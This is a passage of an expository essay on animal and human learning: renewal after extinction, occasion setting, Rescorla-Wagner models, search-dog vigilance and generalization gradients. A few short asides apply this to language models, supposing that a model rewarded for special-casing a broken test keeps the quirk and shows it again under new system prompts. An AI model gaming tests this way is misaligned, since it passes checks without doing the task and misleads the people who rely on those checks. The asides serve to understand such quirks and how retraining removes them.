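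The third kind of evidence is rapid reacquisition. Napier and colleagues (1992) trained rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the response and trained it again. The rabbits relearned it significantly faster than they would have learned it with a new signal. Relearning can also be slower than the original learning, particularly when many extinction trials follow a few training trials. Slow relearning does not necessarily mean erasure, because Bouton and Swartzentruber (1989) found it in rats whose original fear had demonstrably survived. Relearning was faster outside the extinction context.

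Even extensive extinction may not prevent the behavior from returning. In the same 1989 study, rats received eight pairings of a signal with shock, then 84 presentations of the signal alone. Their fear disappeared after about 20 of these, but it still returned in the original chamber after all 84. Other researchers have found ABA and ABC renewal of fear after more than 160 extinction trials. The weaker AAB form may be less durable, since Tamai and Nakajima (2000) eliminated it in fear conditioning by extending extinction.

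The behavior that returns can also resemble the original in detail. *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats* (2026) reports that when rats started responding again, the places where they responded followed the pattern they had developed while responses still earned a reward.

### New learning or partial unlearning?

The simplest explanation for renewal is generalization decrement, the loss of responding when a situation becomes less like the one in which learning took place. A rat learns to press the lever in chamber A, then learns not to press the lever in chamber B, which it treats as a different stimulus. When it returns to A, the first lesson applies again. This explains ABA renewal and why rats press less after a move. But as Bouton and colleagues point out, it does not predict ABC or AAB renewal. A new chamber should weaken both learning to press and learning to stop, and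 this account gives no reason why learning to stop should weaken more.

Bouton's theory explains why extinction depends more on context than the first learning does. Extinction leaves the first learning in place and adds a second meaning, so the signal becomes ambiguous, like the word "Fire!", which people react to differently in a movie theater and at a shooting gallery. The context determines which meaning the animal retrieves. The first meaning applies almost anywhere, but the animal stores the second as an exception tied to the place where it learned it. Elsewhere, the animal doesn't retrieve the exception, and the old behavior returns. Bouton treats spontaneous recovery as the same process, with time as the change in context. Researchers found that a reminder of extinction just before the test weakens both effects, which supports this view.

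Bouton concludes that the exception depends more on context than the rule does because it is learned second, not because it involves learning to hold back. Animals can learn from the start that a signal means no shock is coming, and that learning carries over well to new contexts. Experiments in which a signal predicts two different outcomes in turn also support this conclusion. When a tone predicted shock in chamber A and then food in chamber B, rats returned to A became afraid of the tone again. When food came first and shock second, returning to A brought back their response to food.

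A rival theory holds that extinction erases part of the original learning, and that the context protects the rest. It builds on the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard mathematical account of conditioning from 1972. The model gives each cue i a weight w, and the animal's prediction ŷ is the sum of the weights of all the cues present (or zero, if the sum is negative). After each trial, the weight of every cue that was present changes by

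Δwᵢ = λ · (y − ŷ)

where y is 1 if the shock came and 0 if it did not, and λ is the learning rate. Learning stops when the prediction is correct.

Many researchers think renewal refutes this model. *The computational nature of memory modification* (2017), for example, calls the prediction that extinction is unlearning the model's main weakness. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, reply that the model predicts this only if the theorist leaves out the context. If the chamber is also included as a cue, some of the learning survives.

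An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that training in chamber A has given the tone a weight of 0.8 and the chamber a weight of 0.2, so that together they predict a shock of strength 1. The rat then hears the tone without shock in chamber B, which starts at zero. The prediction of 0.8 is too high, so the tone and chamber B lose weight at the same rate until they cancel out at 0.4 and −0.4. The rat shows no fear, but the tone has kept half its weight because chamber B has become a safety signal. In chamber C, which has no safety signal, the prediction is 0.4. In chamber A, it is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If extinction takes place in A instead, the tone and chamber each lose 0.5 and end at 0.3 and −0.3, so the prediction in chamber B is 0.3. The example ignores the intervals between tones, when the chamber's weight can also change, but it gives the usual ranking, with ABA renewal strongest,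 then ABC, then AAB. AAB renewal was also the weakest in the simulations by Paskewitz and colleagues, but only slightly.

In the Rescorla-Wagner account, the 0.4 that the tone lost is original learning that has been erased, and more would be erased if the context absorbed less of the correction. Under Bouton's theory, the original learning could all still be there.

The partial-unlearning theory does not easily explain experiments like the one by Campese and colleagues, in which each context was the extinction context for a different signal. The theory implies that both contexts are equally good safety signals, so moving a signal from one to the other should make no difference, but the behavior returned. Paskewitz and colleagues can explain this by giving the model extra cues that stand for particular combinations of signal and context. The model then predicts faster extinction after a change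 of context, for which the evidence is mixed. To explain spontaneous recovery, they also have to assume that safety signals fade with time while danger signals do not. An experiment by Hendersen provides some independent evidence for this assumption. After 35 days, a safety signal had lost some of its power to calm rats, while their fear of the danger signal had not changed.

Testing whether the extinction context becomes a safety signal should settle the matter, but the results conflict. Bouton and colleagues cite several experiments that failed to find this, while Paskewitz and colleagues cite one that did. The theories also don't strictly exclude each other. *Translational neuroscience measures of fear conditioning across development* (2013) notes that most research supports new learning, but that some data suggest erasure may also occur in certain cases. Renewal shows that some of the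 original learning survives extinction, but it can't rule out partial erasure.

### Would an animal benefit from relapsing?

These theories describe how a behavior comes back, but not why animals would have evolved to keep trying things that no longer work. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026), in *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild*, argue that relapse only looks strange because a conditioning chamber offers so few options. Outside the laboratory, food that has run out in one place may be available in another, and it often grows back. Hummingbirds and bumblebees remember how long ago they emptied a flower and time their next visit by it, which resembles spontaneous recovery. An animal that leaves a poor feeding site and starts searching at another is doing something like AAB renewal. An animal that permanently erased a way of getting food after a run of failures would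 miss the food when it came back.

Anselme and Güntürkün acknowledge that some of these parallels are loose. A foraging animal usually decides when to move, and it often leaves while some food remains. They also find the natural evidence for ABA renewal less clear, because the contexts in their examples, such as the presence of a predator, matter to the animal in their own right. The theory makes the testable prediction that responding should recover strongly after extinction in species that feed on nectar, which flowers replenish, and less in desert animals that search for seeds scattered by the wind.

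An artificial system can show renewal without any evolutionary history of foraging. Anselme and Güntürkün also describe a simulated animal, controlled by a deep neural network, that showed ABA renewal although nobody had programmed it to. The effect disappeared without experience replay, in which the network keeps training on stored past experiences, so not every way of training will produce renewal.

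### Renewal in the clinic

Therapists often treat a problem in one place and hope the improvement lasts elsewhere. Bouton describes two studies as signs that extinction in people is at least partly specific to its context. In an experiment by Mystkowski and colleagues (2002), students who feared spiders had one session of gradual exposure to a tarantula, either in a room or on a patio. A week later, about 30% of the distress that the session had removed was back when they met the spider in the other place, compared with about 7.5% in the same place. Collins and Brandon (2002) repeatedly exposed social drinkers to the sight and smell of beer until they salivated less and felt less urge to drink. When the researchers tested them in a different room, 69% to 92% of the reduction disappeared.

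*Prevalence of renewal of problem behavior during context changes* (Muething, Call and colleagues, 2020) reports how often this happens in ordinary treatment. The researchers reviewed the records of 67 children and young adults with developmental disabilities whose clinicians had treated their problem behavior and then changed the setting or the person carrying out the treatment. They counted a change as producing renewal if the behavior was more frequent in at least one of the next three sessions than in each of the previous five. Renewal followed 77 of 182 changes (42.3%). The rate of problem behavior tripled in the first session after a change and then declined.

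Later studies with similar methods found lower figures. The largest, *Renewal of challenging behavior in an intensive outpatient clinic* (Aggarwal, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), examined 749 context changes among 98 patients, most of them children. Many had been aggressive, destroyed property or injured themselves. By the same criterion, 25.2% of changes led to renewal, and 71% of patients showed it at least once. The study also counted changes of task, such as moving from reading to mathematics. Renewal followed 27.0% of task changes, 24.7% of changes to a new person and 22.9% of changes to a new setting, but the differences were not statistically significant.

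These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the criterion is met by chance. If a patient's behavior varied randomly from session to session and nothing else changed, there would be a 37.5% chance (3/8) that the worst of eight sessions fell among the last three. The true chance figure is probably lower, because treatment tends to reduce the behavior over time and many sessions may contain none at all, which produces ties. The same count over stretches of treatment in which nothing changed would be a useful comparison. The spider experiment is better evidence in this respect, because it tested people in the original context too.

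The clinical records also combine several kinds of change. Some patients returned to a home or school where the behavior had once been rewarded, as in the ABA design, while others met somebody new, as in ABC. A new task may be harder, so the patient earns fewer rewards, and a parent may not carry out the treatment exactly as a therapist would. The treatments themselves combined extinction with rewards for better alternatives, such as asking for a break.

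Muething and colleagues describe the increases as temporary. In the larger study they shrank more slowly, and where renewal had occurred, the behavior was still above its earlier level after five sessions. *The Need to Distinguish between "Lapse" and "Relapse"* (2025) argues for calling such an increase a "lapse", because continued treatment can usually reverse it. But Bouton and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, a behavior that returns often earns its old reward, as when a former smoker lights a cigarette, and the lapse can then become a relapse. If a quirk returned under a new system prompt in a language model whose weights no longer change after release, further use would neither weaken nor strengthen it. The quirk would keep appearing until somebody noticed and retrained the model.

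## How does a cue come to signal when a rule applies?

In Bouton's theory of extinction, the chamber determines which of a tone's two meanings, shock or no shock, the rat retrieves. In this role, the chamber changes what another signal means, which sets it apart from an ordinary signal of danger or safety. Psychologists have mostly studied this kind of control with brief cues such as lights. An experimenter can present a light alone or before a different cue, which is much harder to do with a chamber.

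Suppose a light comes on, then a tone sounds, and then food arrives. On other trials the tone sounds without the light, and there is no food. A rat in this experiment eventually looks for food during the tone only if the light came first. It could have learned any of these:

- The light predicts food, and the tone is irrelevant.
- A tone after a light is a different stimulus from a tone alone, and predicts food.
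- The tone predicts food, but only after the light.

If the rat has learned the conditional rule about the tone, the light is an occasion setter. According to *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?* (Leising, Nerz and colleagues, 2025), the defining property is that the light changes the effect of the tone independently of any behavior the light produces on its own.

Psychologists call the light the feature and the tone the target. They use two main designs. In the table, L is the light, T is the tone, a plus sign means food, and a minus sign means no food.

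| Design | Trials | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-positive | L → T+, T− | Food follows the tone only if the light came first |
| Feature-negative | L → T−, T+ | Food follows the tone unless the light came first |

What a rat learns depends heavily on timing. In many experiments reviewed in *Occasion Setting* (Fraser and Holland, 2019), the rats mostly learned that the light predicted food when the light and tone came on together. When the light came first, they tended to learn the conditional rule, especially if there was a gap before the tone. One interpretation is that the light indicates whether food is coming, while the tone, which is closer to the food, indicates when. The light also has to be informative. Peter Holland found no occasion setting when food followed half of the tones that came after a light and half of the tones that didn't.

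### Telling an occasion setter from an ordinary signal

Rats prepare for food differently depending on what signals it. When a light predicts food, they rear up on their hind legs and then stand still with their heads in the food cup. When a tone predicts food, they startle and then make short, quick jerks of the head. An observer can therefore tell from a rat's movements which cue it is responding to.

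Ross and Holland (1981) used this to find out how rats solve the feature-positive problem. When the light and tone came on together, the rats reared, just as they did when the light came on alone. When the light came first, they reared at the light and then jerked their heads during the tone. The tone alone had no effect. So the rats had connected the tone with food, and the light determined whether they acted on that connection.

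Robert Rescorla (1985) found something similar in pigeons, which peck at a small lit disk that predicts food but don't peck in response to a sound or a diffuse light by itself. A diffuse cue that signaled when the disk would bring food made the pigeons peck the disk.

Another test is to present the light repeatedly without the tone or food. If the rat responds because the light predicts food, this should extinguish the response. It did when the light and tone had come on together in training. But when the light had come first, the rats stopped rearing at the light and still responded to the tone when it followed the light. Holland found this in several kinds of experiment, and the more recent *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value* reports it too, though it did not appear in a few other experiments. The result makes sense if the light is an occasion setter, because a light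 without a tone provides no evidence about what follows a tone.

In the feature-negative version of this test, Holland first taught rats that a tone would bring no food if a light preceded it, then gave them food after the light alone. The rats came to expect food when they saw the light, but they still responded less to the tone when it followed the light. Morell and Holland (1993) trained rats with two such features, each of which predicted food by itself but also signaled that the target would bring none. When both features appeared together, rats responded more to them, and less to the target, than when either appeared alone.

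### Does an occasion setter affect other cues?

The remaining test, transfer, bears most directly on how widely a learned rule applies. An ordinary signal of food adds to the effect of any other cue that predicts the same food, but in most of Holland's experiments an occasion setter did not. When he presented the light before a cue that he had separately paired with food, the light made little or no difference to the response to that cue.

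That would suggest that the rat learns a specific rule about one light and one tone. But the picture changes when an animal learns several such rules. Holland (1989) gave rats two feature-negative problems during the same period of training, along with a cue X that always brought food:

F₁ → T₁−, T₁+  F₂ → T₂−, T₂+  X+

Each feature (F₁ and F₂) then suppressed responding to the other's target as well as to its own (T₁ and T₂). Neither feature affected responding to X, although X predicted the same food as the targets. In a further experiment the two targets predicted different foods, and each feature still suppressed responding to the other's target. Rats that had learned only one problem showed little or no transfer.

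These rats behaved as if each feature meant that exceptions were in force, which mattered only for cues that had exceptions. F₁ reduced responding to T₂ as well as T₁, so the rats had learned more than "after F₁, T₁ brings no food". But F₁ did not reduce responding to X, so they had not learned the general rule "after F₁, expect no food".

Even this more general rule has limits, since positive and negative occasion setters usually don't affect each other's targets. Javier Morell found that a feature that signaled food for one target had no effect on a target whose own feature signaled no food. Holland trained a single feature to signal food for one target and no food for another. Rats learned both relationships at least as quickly as other rats learned either one alone, which would be surprising if the feature only raised or lowered their general expectation of food.

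Researchers disagree about how general the learning is. Charlotte Bonardi has consistently found less transfer than Holland, for unknown reasons. Holland proposes that training on several problems produces a more general representation of the rules. Bonardi proposes that each rule remains specific, but the animal comes to treat cues that play the same role as partly equivalent. Fraser and Holland consider the two accounts functionally very similar and place both sets of results on one continuum. Transfer is slight or absent after one problem and greater after several, though it is seldom complete. Cues the animal learned about separately remain mostly unaffected.

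The main exception is a cue that once predicted food and then went through extinction. Rescorla and others routinely found that a positive occasion setter increased responding to such a cue, even though the cue had never been trained with an occasion setter. Holland found no such effect in his Pavlovian experiments with food, but found a partial one when rats had to press a lever. Nobody has explained the discrepancy. Rescorla's result fits the idea that extinction itself turns a cue into one with exceptions, which other occasion setters can then affect.

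If language models learned in a similar way, the number of reward errors could matter as well as their content. A model with one quirk tied to one system prompt might show it only under that prompt. A model with several quirks, each tied to its own prompt, might start showing them under each other's prompts while behaving normally under all the rest. This partial spread, which is an inference from the rat experiments, would be easy to miss.

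### Could the light and tone be a single stimulus?

The main alternative to occasion setting is configural learning, in which the animal treats a combination of cues as its own stimulus. People do something like this with the phrase "hot dog", which they don't understand by combining "hot" with "dog". A rat might similarly treat a tone after a light as one stimulus and a tone alone as another, so it would need no rule about when another rule applies. The same could apply to places, with a tone in chamber A and the same tone in chamber B being two stimuli with separate histories.

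John Pearce's configural theory can explain the basic results of all three tests. When the light comes first, only a fading memory of it remains by the time food arrives, so the combination of light and tone resembles the tone much more than the light, and the rat responds as it would to a tone. Presenting the light alone barely changes the response to the combination, because the two are very different. If the experimenter replaces the tone with another cue, most of the combination has changed, so little of the response transfers. When the light and tone come on together, the light can be the more noticeable part, and the predictions reverse. Fraser and Holland accept that passing two or three tests does not prove that a cue is an occasion setter.

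Some researchers reject the configural explanation because it seems to predict the opposite of the observed effects of timing and similarity. One would expect animals to merge two cues most easily when the cues are alike and close together in time, but in rats those conditions discourage occasion setting. Pearce's theory avoids the problem by assuming that animals always merge cues, and that timing and similarity affect only how much the combination resembles its parts. Timing had large effects in Holland's rats but seemed mostly unimportant in Rescorla's pigeons. Nakajima's *Occasion Setting in Animal Cognition Research* lists gaps between cues among the issues that need more discussion.

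*US specificity of occasion setting* proposes varying the outcome as a more direct comparison. If an occasion setter acts on the link between a cue and its outcome, it should transfer better to another cue when that cue predicts the same outcome. Most configural theories predict no such advantage, because the combined stimulus contains no information about the outcome. The results so far are mixed. Bonardi and colleagues found that transfer depended on the outcome, while Holland found substantial transfer between targets that predicted different foods.

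The two ideas may also be less opposed than they seem. Nestor Schmajuk and colleagues built a small neural network in which cues affect the prediction of food both directly and through a layer of hidden units, which can represent combinations of cues. A simplified version with one hidden unit and invented numbers shows how the network solves the feature-positive problem. The tone adds 1 to the prediction of food and 1 to the hidden unit's activity. The light subtracts 1 from that activity, which can't fall below zero. The hidden unit then subtracts its activity from the prediction.

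- Tone alone: the hidden unit is at 1, so the prediction is 1 − 1 = 0.
- Light, then tone: the hidden unit is at 1 − 1 = 0, so the prediction is 1.
- Light alone: the hidden unit is at 0, and so is the prediction.

This network would pass the extinction test. It predicts no food after the light alone, so when no food comes there is no error to learn from, and the light keeps its effect on the response to the tone. The light would also affect a second tone that uses the same hidden unit, but not a cue with only a direct link to food, so transfer depends on how much of the network two problems share. According to Fraser and Holland, the full model, with five hidden units, reproduced most of the results in their review.

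### Chambers as occasion setters

Researchers began to suspect that chambers work like the light because a chamber's effect on a signal often depends little on what the chamber itself predicts. Bouton and Swartzentruber (1986), in *Analysis of the associative and occasion setting properties of contexts*, found that a context could control responding to a signal without measurably becoming a signal of the outcome or its absence. A context could increase responding to a signal that had been trained and then extinguished, but not to one that the outcome had always or only sometimes followed. Bouton and Swartzentruber argued that training followed by extinction makes a signal sensitive to its context.

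However, according to Fraser and Holland, this experiment did not explicitly train the animals to discriminate between contexts, and procedures without such training rarely produce occasion setting with brief cues. This account is hard to reconcile with the full title of the 1986 paper, which describes the contexts as "participating in a Pavlovian discrimination". Dale Swartzentruber (1991) did use explicit discrimination training, and tested whether contexts and brief cues were redundant. An animal that already has one cue for when a tone will bring food tends to learn little about a second cue that provides the same information. Contexts were redundant in this way with occasion setters, but not with ordinary signals.

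The lever-pressing experiments on renewal also fit this account. Time in chamber A without the lever did not weaken the chamber's effect, much as the light keeps its effect on the tone after extinction.

Experiments with people have produced results that don't fit this account, however. In *Extinction Contexts Fail to Transfer Control*, participants judged how likely certain foods were to cause stomach trouble in different restaurants. If a restaurant where one food had stopped causing trouble were a negative occasion setter, it should also have reduced the expectation of trouble from another food that had gone through extinction elsewhere, but it did not. *Failure of transfer of occasion setting between extinction contexts* describes similar experiments with an ABC design (training in context A, extinction in B and testing in C), in which some participants had already experienced extinction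 of a different cue in C. The target response returned just as strongly in these participants as in the others. Extinction in C also had no effect on responses to a cue that had never gone through extinction, so C had not become a general safety signal either.

These results agree with the experiment by Campese and colleagues, in which rats started responding to a sound again in a place where a different sound had undergone extinction. Both suggest that in extinction rats learn an exception for a particular cue in a particular place. This is more specific than the transfer in Holland's rats would suggest, and closer to Bonardi's view. But Fraser and Holland conclude that a context can be an ordinary signal, an occasion setter or both. They also see a growing consensus that in lever pressing the extinction context may inhibit the response directly.

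### Dogs that stop searching

Dogs that search for explosives show how much this can matter in practice. Their handlers want them to search everywhere, but most places contain no explosives. *The role of context specificity in learning* (Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel, 2005) reports four experiments with seven highly trained dogs on very similar paths.

1. The dogs alternated between path A, which always had five hidden explosives, and path B, which never had any. Within a few sessions they searched much less on B, but not on A.
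2. The dogs then worked only on path B, where the researchers hid one explosive every fourth day. The dogs were significantly less likely to find it than they had been to find explosives in the first experiment.
3. The researchers used the same schedule on a new path, C. The dogs searched with more motivation there and were more likely to find the explosive.
4. The dogs returned to path B for 12 daily sessions, each with one hidden explosive. They did not regain their normal motivation to search.

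The third experiment shows that the dogs performed poorly on path B because of their history there, not because explosives were rare. Explosives were just as rare on path C, and the dogs did better. Gazit and colleagues conclude that if training has made a behavior independent of context, extinction will not generalize beyond the place where it happens. Much as in ABC renewal, the dogs' searching carried over to path C, while its suppression stayed local to path B.

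The dogs might have missed explosives on path B because they had stopped searching properly or because they no longer responded to the smell. *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies* (Porritt, Shapiro and colleagues, 2015) provides evidence on this from 21 dogs that repeatedly searched a closed elementary school. For six and a half weeks, seven dogs sometimes found explosives there, seven sometimes found a harmless substance they had also learned to detect, and seven never found a target (Angle and Waggoner, 2017, *Vigilance of Detector Dogs in Repetitive Searches*).

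When the researchers then hid explosives in the school for all the dogs, those that had found nothing there detected only 23% of them. Up to a week earlier, these dogs had done about as well as the others at their original training site. They still knew the smells and how to alert their handlers, but they had become less thorough in the school. The dogs that had found only the harmless substance there detected explosives as well as the dogs that had been finding explosives all along. So the dogs seem to have learned whether searching that building was worthwhile, rather than a separate rule for each smell. This doesn't establish that the school was an occasion setter, since it could instead have suppressed searching directly.

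It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In *A laboratory model of canine search vigilance decrement, I*, Aviles-Rosa, DeChant and colleagues (2023) trained 18 shelter dogs in two almost identical rooms, where the target smell was present on 90% of trials. When the researchers cut this to 10% in one room, performance fell there and stayed high in the other. When they restored the original rate, all the dogs recovered. Aviles-Rosa and colleagues report that Porritt's dogs also caught up with the others after six searches with explosives present. The dogs on path B did not recover in 12 sessions, but they found at most one explosive in each, and they had learned on path A to expect five.

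## What makes learned behavior spread widely, and what ties it down?

The search dogs applied their original training on path C, but not what they had learned on path B, that searching was pointless. To measure how far a behavior spreads, psychologists often reward it with one stimulus present, then test it with others that differ from the original by known amounts. They call the curve of responses across these stimuli a generalization gradient. The behavior is local if the curve drops steeply on either side of the trained stimulus, and broad if the curve is flat.

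### Colors and tones

Guttman and Kalish (1956) rewarded pigeons for pecking a disk lit in one color, then tested them with other colors. The birds pecked most at the color that had earned food. According to Scientific American's *Experiments in Discrimination* (1958), their pecking rate fell in proportion to the difference in wavelength. Many other species show similar patterns. Ghirlanda and Enquist reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and other animals in *A century of generalization* (2003), and concluded that many features of generalization are universal.

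Jenkins and Harrison (1960) got a very different result with sound. Their pigeons earned food by pecking while a 1,000-hertz tone played. For one group, the tone was on whenever the chamber was lit and pecking was possible. These birds later pecked equally at every pitch in a test from 300 to 3,500 hertz, according to *Chapter 7* of an online textbook from the University of Louisiana. Other birds also had periods without the tone, when pecking earned nothing. *Searching for nothing* (2023) reports that these birds pecked fast at pitches close to 1,000 hertz and more slowly at pitches further away.

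Contrast is this second kind of training, which rewards a behavior when some feature is present but not when it is absent. The tone had accompanied every reward in both groups, but it controlled pecking only in the birds that had also pecked without reward when the tone was off.

Color may have affected pecking without any contrast because the pigeons had learned to tell colors apart long before the experiment. To test this, Riley and Leuin raised birds in light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometers, and trained them to peck a disk of the same color. The birds still pecked more at 569 nanometers than at 550, which suggests that some of the slope is innate. But Kerr, Ostapoff and Rubel found a flat gradient for sound in birds raised with a single sound, and Peterson found fairly flat color gradients in ducklings raised in light of one color, so experience seems to matter for both sound and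 color.

Training can include a contrast that the experimenter didn't plan. In *Stimulus Generalization in Mice during Pavlovian Eyeblink Conditioning* (2022), mice learned to blink at a 10-kilohertz tone. They later blinked on 67% of trials with that tone, 55% at 20 kilohertz and 38% at 2 kilohertz. The mice were trained with only one tone, but they had heard plenty of silence between trials, much like the pigeons that pecked without the tone.

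Training animals to tell stimuli apart does not always sharpen the generalization gradient, though. *Discrimination training affects stimulus generalization in mice during Pavlovian eyeblink conditioning* (2024) added a second tone that was never paired with a puff of air to the eye. When that tone was 4 kilohertz, blinking fell from 73% at 10 kilohertz to 30% at 2 kilohertz. When it was 9 or 9.5 kilohertz, pitch had no significant effect on blinking. Perhaps the mice couldn't learn to tell such similar tones apart, but the groups were also small, with at most eight mice each.

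More practice also makes gradients steeper. Hearst and Koresko rewarded pigeons for pecking a disk with a vertical line on it. After two sessions, the birds pecked a vertical line about 50% more than a horizontal one, and after 14 sessions, more than three times as much. A delay between training and testing flattens gradients, perhaps because the animal forgets some of the original stimulus's distinguishing details.

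Contrast between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli can even make an animal respond most to a stimulus it never encountered in training. *The Differential Reinforcement of Low Rates and Stimulus Control* (Kramer, 1970) describes an experiment in which Hanson (1959) rewarded pigeons with food for pecking at a 550-nanometer light. Each of four groups also saw one unrewarded light with a longer wavelength, between 555 and 590 nanometers. All four groups later pecked most at 540 nanometers, shifted away from the unrewarded light. Birds trained without an unrewarded light pecked most at 550.

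The peak can shift even when the less favorable color is sometimes rewarded. In a similar experiment by Guttman (1959), pecking at 570 nanometers brought food about every five minutes, compared with every minute at 550, and the peak again moved to 540.

### How cues compete

The Rescorla-Wagner model, which came up earlier as an account of extinction, offers an explanation for the flat gradient. In the model, cues that are present together compete to predict the reward. A slightly fuller version of its rule gives each cue its own salience, α, which represents how noticeable the cue is:

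Δwᵢ = αᵢ · (y − ŷ)

The weight wᵢ is the cue's strength, and y and ŷ are again the outcome and the summed prediction.

Suppose a task cue T, such as a light that signals when to press a lever, always appears in context C, and a reward always follows. T has a salience of 0.4 and C has 0.1. On the first trial the prediction is 0, so the error is 1, and T gains 0.4 while C gains 0.1. The next prediction is 0.5, so each cue gains half as much as before.

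| After trial | Strength of T | Strength of C | Prediction for the next trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

C was present for every reward, but it ends with only a fifth of the total strength because T was more noticeable. If T appears somewhere else, the prediction is still 0.8, so the behavior spreads there too.

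If T also appears outside C without reward, each of those trials weakens T. On the next rewarded trial in C, the two cues together predict less than the full reward, so both gain strength. The next unrewarded trial weakens T again but leaves C unchanged, because C is absent. This continues until T has fallen to 0 and C has risen to 1. The behavior is then entirely local to C, although the rewarded trials have not changed.

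That calculation ignores learning about the places where T goes unrewarded. If there is only one such place, and it is as noticeable as C, the model predicts that it will become a safety signal and partly protect T, as in the earlier extinction example. T ends at 0.44 and C at 0.56, so the behavior would still spread to a third place at a little under half strength. If the unrewarded trials are spread over ten such places, T falls to 0.09 and C rises to 0.91. With n such places, T ends at 4/(5 + 4n). So contrast should keep a behavior more local when the unrewarded trials cover many different situations.

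Variety among the rewarded trials should do the opposite. If T brings a reward in five different contexts and no trials go unrewarded, T ends at 0.95 instead of 0.8.

In Jenkins and Harrison's chamber, the lit disk would correspond to T and the tone to C. For the birds that always heard the tone, the disk could have gained most of the strength, so changing the pitch made little difference. Silent periods without food would have weakened the disk and strengthened the tone. Color is different because it is a property of the disk, which a pigeon looks at to peck. Rudolph and Van Houten (1977) tested this explanation by having pigeons peck an unlit key in the dark. With no bright disk to compete with the tone, the birds pecked less as the pitch changed, even without silent periods in their training.

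### Where the rule falls short

The contrast example has the same structure as the occasion-setting problem in which a tone brings food only after a light. The Rescorla-Wagner rule's only solution is for the light itself to come to predict food.

A model that gives each cue a single strength describes Holland's rats fairly well when the light and tone came on together. But when the light came first, it became an occasion setter, which a single strength can't represent. The distinction affects how far a behavior spreads, because a context that predicts rewards by itself would encourage many things an animal does there, while an occasion setter would affect only certain cues or actions.

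*Revision of Retrieval Theory of Forgetting* (Rosas, Callejas Aguilera et al., 2006) raises two further objections, both based on renewal. If returning to chamber A brings a behavior back because A itself has some strength, then leaving A in the first place should have weakened the behavior by as much, but in Pavlovian experiments it usually doesn't.

Their other objection is that the rule cannot explain AAB renewal, where only the test takes place in a new context. The earlier calculation did predict some AAB renewal, because the tone and the chamber began extinction at 0.8 and 0.2 and then lost strength at equal rates, leaving the tone with some strength at the end. But if the tone is four times as salient as the chamber throughout, it loses 0.8 while the chamber loses 0.2, so both reach zero together and the behavior should not return. The rule can therefore produce AAB renewal only if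 the relative salience of the cues changes between training and extinction, or if something else prevents them from reaching zero together.

### Why the first lesson travels

In Bouton's theory of extinction, the first lesson an animal learns about a signal is the general rule, and a conflicting second lesson is an exception tied to the context where it was learned. This depends on the order of the lessons rather than their content. Nelson (2002) tested the theory by reversing the usual order, so that animals first learned that no outcome would follow a signal, and then that an outcome would. Their learning that the outcome would follow now depended on context.

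Bouton proposes a statistical reason for treating the two lessons differently. Suppose a sound signals danger in 90% of the places where an animal might hear it. The animal's first experience of the sound will then involve danger nine times out of ten. If a later experience conflicts with the first, the animal will usually be right to treat the later one as a local exception.

In the theory, a tone alone activates the original link between the tone and shock. Extinction adds the exception as a second link, which inhibits the expectation of shock. This second link works something like a logical AND, becoming active only when the tone and the extinction context are both present.

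Relearning a behavior after losing it can also change how widely it spreads. *Context-outcome associations mediate context-switch effects in a human predictive learning task*, by León, Abad and Rosas, cites Nelson (2009), who found that when rats relearned something that conflicting training had suppressed, the relearned behavior depended on context. The rats may have relearned it as an exception to the conflicting training, which was itself an exception to the first lesson.

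It isn't obvious whether a reward error acts as the first lesson or as a later exception. A language model has usually learned to write honest solutions before it meets a broken test, so special-casing the number 7 conflicts with an earlier lesson. By Bouton's reasoning, the quirk should then be the local exception. But if the model had no settled behavior in the area where the error occurs, the quirk would be the first lesson, and a later correction would be the exception. This inference from animal experiments assumes that the order of training affects language models in a similar way.

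### Does ambiguity make the place matter?

Rosas and his colleagues at the University of Jaén agree that second lessons often depend on context, but give a different reason. They argue that when a second lesson conflicts with the first, the signal becomes ambiguous, which leads animals and people to attend to their surroundings. On this account, they then tie everything they learn to those surroundings, including simple first lessons that conflict with nothing.

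Ambiguity is one of five influences on attention in Rosas and colleagues' theory. The others are how much experience the learner has with the context, any instructions given to people, whether the context provides useful information, and how noticeable it is. Preston, Dickinson and Mackintosh (1986) illustrate the role of useful information. Some of their rats had to use the context to work out which of two cues would bring the outcome, while for others the same cue brought it in every context. The rats also learned about a third cue with one consistent meaning. Responding to this third cue extinguished faster in a different context, but only in the rats that had needed the context for the other problem.

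Rosas, García-Gutiérrez and Callejas-Aguilera (2006), in *Effects of context change upon retrieval of first and second-learned information*, tested the two accounts against each other. They asked students to judge how likely various foods were to cause illness in diners at two imaginary restaurants, the Canadian Cabin and the Swiss Cow. The main experiment involved three foods, X, Y and Z:

- X caused one illness in restaurant A, and later a different one there.
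- Y caused the first illness in restaurant A, and appeared only after X had changed its effect.
- Z caused the first illness in restaurant B throughout.

Y and Z each had a single meaning. In Bouton's account, the students should have applied both lessons in either restaurant. But if ambiguity draws attention to context, the change in X should have tied the lesson about Y to restaurant A.

Before X changed, the choice of restaurant made no difference to judgments about X or Z. Afterwards, it made a large difference. These are the students' average ratings, from 0 to 100, of how likely each food was to cause the first illness:

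| Food | In the restaurant where they learned about it | In the other restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| X | 24.58 | 42.90 |
| Y | 86.67 | 52.10 |
| Z | 85.42 | 45.00 |

The attention theory predicts the result for Y. The result for Z is more surprising, because nothing ambiguous had happened in restaurant B, and the same lesson had applied in both restaurants earlier in the experiment. Rosas and colleagues suggest that once the students began paying attention to one restaurant, they paid attention to both. If so, one food with inconsistent effects was enough to make unrelated lessons more local.

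This is striking evidence, but it comes from only 12 students. Their ratings in the other restaurant were all fairly close to 50, so they may just have become unsure whether anything they had learned in one restaurant applied in the other. A companion experiment with 32 students supported the result for Y less clearly. Ratings of Y in the other restaurant were lower when X had changed its effect than when it had not, but the overall statistical test narrowly missed significance (p = .06).

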